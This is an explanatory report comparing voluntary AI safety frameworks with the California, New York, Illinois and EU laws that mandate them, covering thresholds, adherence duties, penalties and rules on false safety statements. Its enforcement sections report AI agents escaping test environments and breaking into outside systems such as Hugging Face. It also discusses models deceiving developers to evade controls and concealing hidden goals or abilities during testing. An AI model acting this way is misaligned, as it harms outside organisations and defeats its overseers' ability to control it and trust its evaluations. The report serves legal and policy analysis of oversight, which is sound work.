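# What Legal Mandates Add to and Drop from Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks

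## What do voluntary safety frameworks contain, and which laws now require one?

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will test them for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it will do if it finds that ability. For example, a model might help someone prepare a biological attack, or carry out a cyberattack alone. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. The European Union's AI Act works less directly, by imposing duties on developers that most of the companies concerned have agreed to meet by adopting a framework.

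A framework that a company publishes by choice is a voluntary framework. A law that requires one is a framework mandate.

### A promise with a condition

A voluntary framework centers on an if-then promise that the company will take specified precautions if a model reaches a specified ability. Suppose a company fears its models may become skilled hackers. It writes that if a model can break into a copy of a hospital's computer network without human help, the company will release that model only to vetted security firms. It will also move the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model, which anyone who copies them can use to run it) to machines that very few employees can reach. The company then runs the hospital test on every new model. Most fail, and the company releases them as usual. When one passes, the company does not release it until both precautions are in place.

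In safety frameworks, the hospital test is called an evaluation, and the level of ability that triggers the promise is a capability threshold. The precautions are called safeguards, or "mitigations" in the statutes. The promise to wait is a pause commitment, under which the company stops developing or releasing a model if it cannot keep the model's risks acceptable.

The if-then form suits a field in which nobody knows when a dangerous ability will appear, because the company need not predict the date or take precautions before they are needed. Its weakness is that the precautions never take effect if the threshold is vague or a test underrates the model.

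Real frameworks have the same structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces the central passages of each. Anthropic's policy pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". A model reaches one of these thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the "High" level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's staff trace the main ways a model could cause a particular harm, then set the threshold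 at the smallest set of abilities the model would need to cause it.

### The usual parts

METR found nine parts that recur across the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

| Part | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new precautions | 9 |
| Model weight security | How it will keep outsiders and unauthorized staff from taking the weights | 11 |
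| Deployment mitigations | Access limits, filters and similar measures against misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How its tests will draw out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who, inside and outside, checks that it follows the policy | 12 |
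| Updates | How and when it will revise the policy | 12 |

Six of the twelve frameworks have all nine parts: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's has four. Every company describes some safeguards and some oversight. Fewer include the parts that could force a company to give up a product, or that keep it from passing its own tests too easily.

A tick in METR's table is also a low bar, because it means only that a framework addresses a subject, however weakly. xAI is among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but its framework describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". Magic, a small developer of coding models, gave illustrative levels and promised to work out the detailed evaluations before it released a frontier model.

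The frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some frameworks add a model's ability to copy itself and keep running on outside servers, or to persuade people on a large scale. Cohere's mostly covers other risks, including malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

### From one policy to twelve

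METR put forward the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish such protocols and pledged not to proceed with a model if they could not keep its risks within their own limits. Four more companies signed later.

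By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Twenty had promised one in the Seoul commitments, so at least eight signatories had published nothing that METR counted. The commitments gave no authority the power to make them publish.

### Why a voluntary practice was not enough

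In the findings that open the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lawmakers credit the major developers with having made frameworks "an industry best practice" but object that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory, standardized and objective. New York's legislature repeated the finding almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

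METR's table supports the complaint. Only seven of the twelve frameworks described how hard the company tries to bring out a model's full abilities.

The legislators objected only to gaps in what the public and the government could learn. They did not find that the companies' thresholds were too high or their safeguards too weak. California's legislature ends its findings by stating that it intends to create more transparency, and it concedes that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care". A law written to fill gaps in information will mostly require companies to write about certain topics and let them decide what to do about each one.

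*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law, defends that choice. Lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. California's approach is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, but gives public bodies the power to check their claims. How well this works depends on the checking, and the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

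### The four mandates

| Mandate | In force | Who is covered | Who receives filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in the state | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois Act | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
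| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the EU Code | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. By then, New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which took a different approach. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if lawmakers would amend it immediately. The New York Law Journal (2025) judged that the amended version went no further in substance than SB 53. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026.

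That judgment holds for the framework duty, where the two statutes nearly match, but it holds less well elsewhere. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), pointed to marked differences in other provisions and to the new office's power to make rules. The office may consider requiring companies to report or publish more than the statute lists, so New York's requirements could grow without another legislative vote.

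Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as largely modeled on the two earlier laws, and as the first state AI law to require companies to hire independent auditors. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must begin filing a disclosure statement with the state and developers must begin reporting serious incidents. The requirements to have a framework and to have it audited start a year later. The delay matters little for the framework itself, because a company large enough to fall under the Illinois Act will usually be covered by SB 53 already. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) similarly argues that the three states' laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers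 of the most advanced models operate nationwide.

In each of these states, a company posts its framework on its own website without needing official approval first. The agencies in the table receive other documents, mainly incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally.

### Who and what the state laws cover

The three states use nearly identical wording for their main definitions. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. For example, if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a first training run and another 3 × 10^25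 to refine the result, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must have a framework. Smaller ones have lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report on each new model and not making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

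"Catastrophic risk" sets the subject of the whole framework. For a risk to qualify, it has to be foreseeable and material. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of it, has to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of that harm has to come from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

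- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude risks that come from information people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model's combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

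This definition is narrower than the concerns of some voluntary frameworks. A model that helped thousands of criminals steal small sums in separate frauds could do more than $1 billion in damage without any single incident reaching that amount. The definition also excludes discriminatory outputs, which Cohere and NVIDIA both cover. It is broad in another respect, because it covers development, storage and use as well as release, so a model that never leaves the company can still pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

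All three laws also use the terms "deploy" and "critical safety incident." To deploy a model is to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it (Illinois also exempts research). A critical safety incident is any of four events: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control over a model that causes death or injury; or a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

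A threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations will become outdated, so California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

### The ten topics

Each state requires a framework to address the same ten topics. The right-hand column compares them with the nine common parts METR found in voluntary frameworks. "No" means a topic is not among those nine, though a particular company may have written about it.

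| What the framework must address | Already usual in voluntary frameworks? |
|---|---|
| 1. How the company draws on national and international standards and on industry best practice | No |
| 2. How it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them | Yes (9 of 12) |
| 3. How it applies mitigations in light of those tests | Yes (12 of 12) |
| 4. How it reviews the test results and the mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house | In part: 9 of 12 had conditions for holding back a release |
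| 5. How it uses outside parties to assess risks and mitigations | In part: all 12 covered oversight, of which outside review is one form |
| 6. How and when it revises the framework, and when a changed model needs a new public report | Yes for revision (12 of 12) |
| 7. How it secures unreleased model weights | Yes (11 of 12 covered weight security) |
| 8. How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | No |
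| 9. What internal governance ensures that all this happens | Yes (12 of 12) |
| 10. How it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight | No, though OpenAI's "Critical" level applied during development |

About half the items on the list put existing practice into statutory language. Most of the new items concern what happens inside the company or after something has gone wrong. The statutes also omit some parts of the voluntary frameworks. They do not require a company to state how it draws out a model's full abilities, how often it tests, or under what conditions it would stop.

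California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic on the list, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording gives officials firmer ground for calling a vague paragraph inadequate. Under either wording, the developer chooses the content of its answer. A developer that sets a very high threshold for dangerous capability and explains how it did so has addressed the second topic.

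### The European route

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced models, to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its models. The Act does not require these providers to write a safety framework, but those that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter (the EU Code) commit to writing one.

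Signing is optional. Providers may follow the Code or show by other suitable means that they comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have signed, or to be complying with the Code's chapters "another way". If he is right, the office measures all providers against the Code, and signing mainly makes it easier for them to show that they meet its standards.

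The Code is also more exacting than the state statutes about what goes into the document. A signatory must:

- define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached;
- justify the tiers, and describe the mitigations that belong to each;
- estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far;
- name the points during a model's life at which it will run lighter evaluations;
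- assign responsibility for each part of the process.

The signatory may go ahead with development and release only if it has found the risks acceptable. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to reduce risk, so the public may see much less. With its tiers and its condition for going ahead, the Code is closer to the if-then promise of the voluntary frameworks than any of the three state laws.

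For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this against model providers. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, examine models, order measures to reduce risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026; European Commission). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A separate amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delays the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but does not affect these powers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while the amendment was still under negotiation.

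So far, the Commission has used the mildest of its powers. Its officials regard technical talks with providers as their first tool, and said before August that these would continue. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers and that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

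In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents over the summer in which AI agents at the two companies had escaped from test environments and broken into the systems of outside organizations. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment and security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations may open in December or January. As of 6 December, however, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

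Limited capacity is one of two things that could keep it from going much further. Lawfare reports that the civil society group Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups added that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, which the EU has to be able to verify.

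The other is the scope of the Act, which exempts research. Both break-outs happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubts in October about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission opens its investigations, it will have to defend that reading early on.

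## What changes when a company is legally bound to follow its own framework?

Until 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework faced no penalty specifically for doing so. It could skip a test it had promised to run, or delete the promise, and answer only to critics, customers and its own staff. An attorney general might have sued under consumer protection law, but would usually have had to show that the company misled people. SB 53 makes the breach itself unlawful by requiring companies to comply with their published frameworks. The New York and Illinois laws contain the same adherence duty.

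### Write, implement, comply with, publish

A single sentence of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a frontier AI framework. The RAISE Act uses the same verbs. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, contains the full text of SB 53.

A company's framework has to be a document that sets out its protocols, covers the ten topics, and applies to its frontier models. Even careful unwritten practices do not count.

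The company publishes its framework by posting it on its own website. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Blacked-out promises are still part of the framework, so the full text could become evidence.

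Neither statute defines "implement" or "comply with". On a natural reading, a company implements a framework by setting up the staff and procedures it describes, and complies by following those procedures each time. If a framework promises that a review board will approve every release, a company that never appoints the board has failed to implement the framework, while one that appoints the board but releases a model without asking it has failed to comply.

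The difference matters less than it seems, because the penalty clauses do not mention implementation. They cover four failures:

- not publishing or filing a required document that meets the law's requirements;
- making a false or misleading statement of a kind the law forbids;
- not reporting an incident;
- not complying with the company's own framework.

An attorney general would therefore have to treat the missing board as a failure to comply. It counts as one only because the company had promised to have a board.

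The duty to "comply with" a framework also covers promises that the law doesn't require. No state requires a pause commitment, but a company that includes one in its framework must honor it for as long as the commitment stays there. The company can avoid this duty by making the promise in a separate document. But the statutes define a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk, so a passage on discriminatory outputs probably creates no legal duty even if it appears in the same document. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

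### What a breach can cost

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | New York's attorney general |
| Illinois Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Illinois's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

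In California and New York, the penalty, up to a maximum, depends on how severe the violation was. Both states' penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, even though smaller developers also have some duties under these laws.

Private individuals cannot sue for these penalties. Someone harmed after a company skips a test would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, and both statutes leave those rights intact. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer may also argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

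The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than half an hour. Under the EU's 3 percent rule, its maximum fine would be $600 million, equal to 600 violations in California at $1 million each. The EU fine, however, punishes a breach of the AI Act itself, so a company that ignored its framework would risk the fine if it failed as a result to assess or reduce risk as the Act requires.

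The lawsuit probably puts more pressure on a company than the penalty does. The state could demand internal records, and a judgment would establish publicly that the company had not done what it promised.

### A missed test

The company in the earlier example, which tests whether its models can hack a copy of a hospital's network, is now a large frontier developer. Its framework reads: "We will run the hospital test before we release a frontier model." In March the company releases a new model without running the test, because its engineers are busy and the previous model came nowhere near breaking in. In June an employee reports this to California's attorney general.

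To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to show that:

1. the company was a large frontier developer and the model was a frontier model;
2. the framework in force on the day of release contained the promise;
3. the company released the model;
4. it had not run the test.

Under SB 53, the attorney general would not have to show that the model hurt anyone or that the company meant to break its framework. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework. An honest oversight is still a breach, although the penalty may be smaller.

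The fourth point would be the hardest to prove, because the company holds the records. SB 53 helps by requiring a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a transparency report summarizing the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. If the report does not mention the hospital test, outsiders can notice the omission. If it describes a test that never took place, the company has also made a false statement.

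SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the law, and they can sue if it punishes them for doing so. The RAISE Act has no such protection of its own.

The laws do not define a "violation", so the size of the penalty is uncertain. On the simplest reading, each release without the test is one violation, and a single violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company released three models without testing them, California could seek up to $3 million. Under the RAISE Act, the total could reach $7 million, with up to $1 million for the first release and $3 million for each of the others. The Act does not specify whether the second and third releases count as "subsequent"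 violations if no court has yet ruled on the first, but this total assumes they do.

An attorney general might instead try to count every day the untested model stayed on the market. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, wrote that penalties could depend on a breach's duration as well as its severity, but the statutes mention only severity. Elsewhere in the RAISE Act, New York's legislature set a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file a required disclosure statement. That suggests it would have written a daily penalty for violating a framework if it had wanted one.

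The case also depends heavily on how the company phrased its promise.

| Wording in the framework | What the attorney general must show besides the missing test |
|---|---|
| "We will run the test before release" | Nothing more |
| "We will run the test before release if the model can work alone for long periods" | That the model had this ability |
| "We will run the test before release as appropriate" | That running the test was appropriate for this model |
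| "We may run the test before release" | Nothing would be enough, because the company kept the choice |

If the framework says the company will run the test "as appropriate", the trial becomes a dispute between experts. The company would argue that the previous model's poor result made another test unnecessary, and a court might hesitate to overrule its engineers. If the framework says only that the company "may" run the test, skipping it doesn't break a promise.

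The duty therefore constrains companies most when their promises are precise, which gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. xAI had already written that it "may utilize" its thresholds. How far states can resist vague promises depends on how much detail they can require, and New York's "in detail" wording gives it more room to do so than California has. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it begins to carry out SB 53.

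### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

A dispute over conditional wording arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Nolan reported that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

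OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the views of internal experts. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

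Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an older, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests.

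A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. If the safeguards depended only on the "High" level, OpenAI's failure to apply them would be a breach, whatever the model's autonomy. If they also depended on autonomy, the state would have to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI says it cannot measure directly. The explanation in OpenAI's safety report could support the company's reading, but it would carry more weight if OpenAI had published it before needing to rely on it.

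No official action on the complaint has become public. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Changing the framework

A company can also avoid a breach by changing its promise before it acts. In California and New York, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

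The statutes do not define "material", require official approval or set any standard for the justification. They also do not stop a company from weakening its framework. A company could drop the hospital test one day, start selling the untested model the next, and then explain that the test had stopped being informative.

This is the main reason to doubt that the duty requires much of companies. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as a low floor for a similar reason. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, but it must communicate honestly about the plan and not violate it.

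The duty still has some force, because the company has to change its framework before departing from it, and has to publish the change with an explanation. If it skips the test for a March release and deletes the promise in April, the release is still a breach. The statutes penalize a failure to comply, and although they don't address this case explicitly, nothing in them lets a later amendment excuse an earlier failure. Journalists, rivals and legislators can read the company's explanation, and if it is misleading, it may break the ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk.

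The 30-day period weakens this reply. A company could change its framework, release a model the same day and publish the new text four weeks later. During those weeks, the public would be reading a promise the company had already dropped. An attorney general could argue that the duty to comply applies to the published version until a new one replaces it. The company could answer that the law expressly gives it 30 days. Neither statute resolves which version binds the company in the meantime, and this would matter most in a dispute over a hurried release.

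A company might also call a change a clarification. A real clarification does not change what the company promised, so the company does not have to publish a new version or justify it. OpenAI described its statement about GPT-5.3-Codex as a clarification. If a court found that the statement had narrowed the framework, OpenAI would have needed to follow the rules on modifications.

The adherence duty therefore prevents a company from quietly departing from its framework, or from excusing a breach afterward. It does little to stop a company from openly lowering its standards. EU law goes further, because the duties in Article 55 apply whatever a provider's framework contains. A provider that deleted a useful test would still have to show that it met those duties.

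### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no attorney general had announced a penalty for breaking a framework. Only California's could have, because the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and the Illinois framework duty takes effect a year later.

California has gone to court over AI safety, but under older laws. OpenAI's break-out in July 2026 targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring more broadly whether AI companies were complying with California law. Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

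On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

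In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the suit has two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Public nuisance covers conduct that endangers the community. The complaint's title page cites both grounds but not SB 53. The state might still use SB 53 as the case develops, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute.

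The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 does not. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls unlawful. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The legislature left room for such a suit because SB 53 adds to a company's other legal duties without replacing them.

SB 53 may also fit the facts poorly. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that the law did not cover the attack. This is clearest for the incident rules, most of which apply only when there is death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. But the duty to follow the framework has no minimum level of harm. It would apply if OpenAI had promised in its framework to contain or monitor its test models to protect against catastrophic risk, and had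 not done so.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the introduction does not identify those policies as part of the published framework. The legal duty to follow the framework does not cover internal policies outside it.

The investigation has also shown how hard it can be to establish what a company did. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. A case over a missed test would depend on the same kind of internal records.

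### Federal preemption

According to Barmann, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November 2026, so no such law has displaced the state mandates. By its own terms, SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force targets California's AI laws, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed SB 53 among the state's current laws on 17 November.

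## When is a false statement about AI safety unlawful?

A large developer may weaken its framework openly, but it may not lie about it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act all contain the same two bans, of which only California's are in force so far:

- No frontier developer, large or small, may make a statement that is "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks its models pose, or about how it manages them.
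- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about how it implements or complies with its framework.

California's bans on false statements cover blog posts and interviews with the chief executive, as well as official documents. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone believed a false statement or suffered harm from it.

The two bans cover only false statements about catastrophic risk or the company's framework. A company that falsely claims its chatbot is safe for children breaks neither ban, unless the claim also concerns one of those subjects.

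### "Materially"

None of the three statutes defines "materially", but courts and regulators have long used the concept in other areas of law. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, treats a claim as material in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice.

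State courts will probably need to imagine a different reader, because the new laws are meant to inform the public and the government. A sensible test of materiality would be whether the truth would have changed a reasonable reader's view of the danger or of how the company handles it. Reporting that a test was run 210 times when it was run 201 times is probably immaterial, but reporting that a model fell short of a capability threshold it had reached is plainly material.

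A statement can also mislead when every word is true. Suppose a company tests whether a model helps people plan a biological attack, once with novices and once with trained biologists. It finds that the model doesn't help the novices but helps the biologists a great deal. If the company reports only the novices' result, readers will wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

However, the bans do not expressly mention omissions. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, would prohibit omitting a material fact from certain certifications to the attorney general. Without such wording, an attorney general will find it harder to challenge complete silence than a half-truth.

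### The good-faith exception

Both bans exempt a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". To qualify, the company must have believed what it said and had good enough grounds for saying it.

| What happened | Honest? | Reasonable? | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful test missed an ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody checked the results before publication | Yes | No | No |
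| The data supported the claim, but the company knew of a flaw in the data | No | No | No |

The statutes do not specify who must prove good faith. A party that relies on an exception must ordinarily prove that it applies, and here the company also holds most of the evidence.

The phrase "under the circumstances" points to what the company knew, or should have known, when it made the statement. If the company repeats the claim after learning that it is false, it makes a new statement and loses the protection. The laws do not specify whether keeping the old statement on its website also counts as making a new one.

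Reasonableness is hardest to judge when a company claims that a model lacks some dangerous property. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioral tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it has no hidden goals. A model that conceals a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They call a claim "fragile" if independent parties cannot reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence does not support the step from test to claim, though such a claim may still be true.

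A company can therefore safely write "our tests found no sign of hidden goals". If it writes "the model has no hidden goals" based only on behavioral tests, a court might find the claim unreasonable even if everyone at the company believed it.

Seth and Sankarapu count SB 53 among the laws that presume evidence outsiders cannot currently check. That is a broad reading of the statute, which requires companies to summarize their assessments but not to declare a model free of hidden goals. A company faces this verification problem mainly when it volunteers such a declaration.

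### Transparency reports

Many of the statements that courts may have to judge will come from transparency reports, which a frontier developer must publish on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

| Every frontier developer must give | Large frontier developers must also summarize |
|---|---|
| Its website | The catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework |
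| A way for people to contact it | The results |
| The model's release date | How far outside evaluators were involved |
| The languages it supports | Other steps taken to fulfill the framework |
| The kinds of output it produces, such as text or images | |
| Its intended uses | |
| General restrictions on its use | |

Nothing in the left-hand column directly concerns catastrophic risk, so a small developer can publish a complete report without mentioning it. A large developer must commit itself to results, but the word "summarize" leaves it much freedom over how much detail to give. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists testing disclosures among the requirements lawmakers removed when they narrowed SB 1047, the stricter bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

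Many companies already publish a system card, a technical report on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. If the card contains the required items, it counts as the transparency report, and the company does not need to write a separate one. The bans then apply to the whole card, so the company must avoid material falsehoods even in sections that no law required, such as extra pages on biological risk.

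The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that large developers provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. A researcher could then collect results from many reports automatically and look for inconsistencies.

### Redaction

The rules on redacting frameworks also apply to transparency reports, including those of small developers. A company decides for itself what to redact, for example to protect public safety or comply with another law, but it must explain its redactions as far as it safely can.

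For example, a company might report a test of whether its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. It could redact the name of the virus and the laboratory steps, and readers would still learn that the test took place and how the model performed. If it redacted a bad result but left a reassuring sentence beside it, the remaining text could be misleading, and the right to redact does not exempt the company from the bans.

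The company must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an attorney general can later compare what it published with what it removed. SB 53 does not require the company to hand it over, so California's attorney general would have to demand it in an investigation or lawsuit. In Illinois, independent auditors will have access to the unredacted versions from 2028.

The five-year duty covers only what the company removed. None of the three laws expressly requires the company to keep the test records behind a statement it published in full, although those records would usually show whether the statement was true.

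### A sentence in a system card

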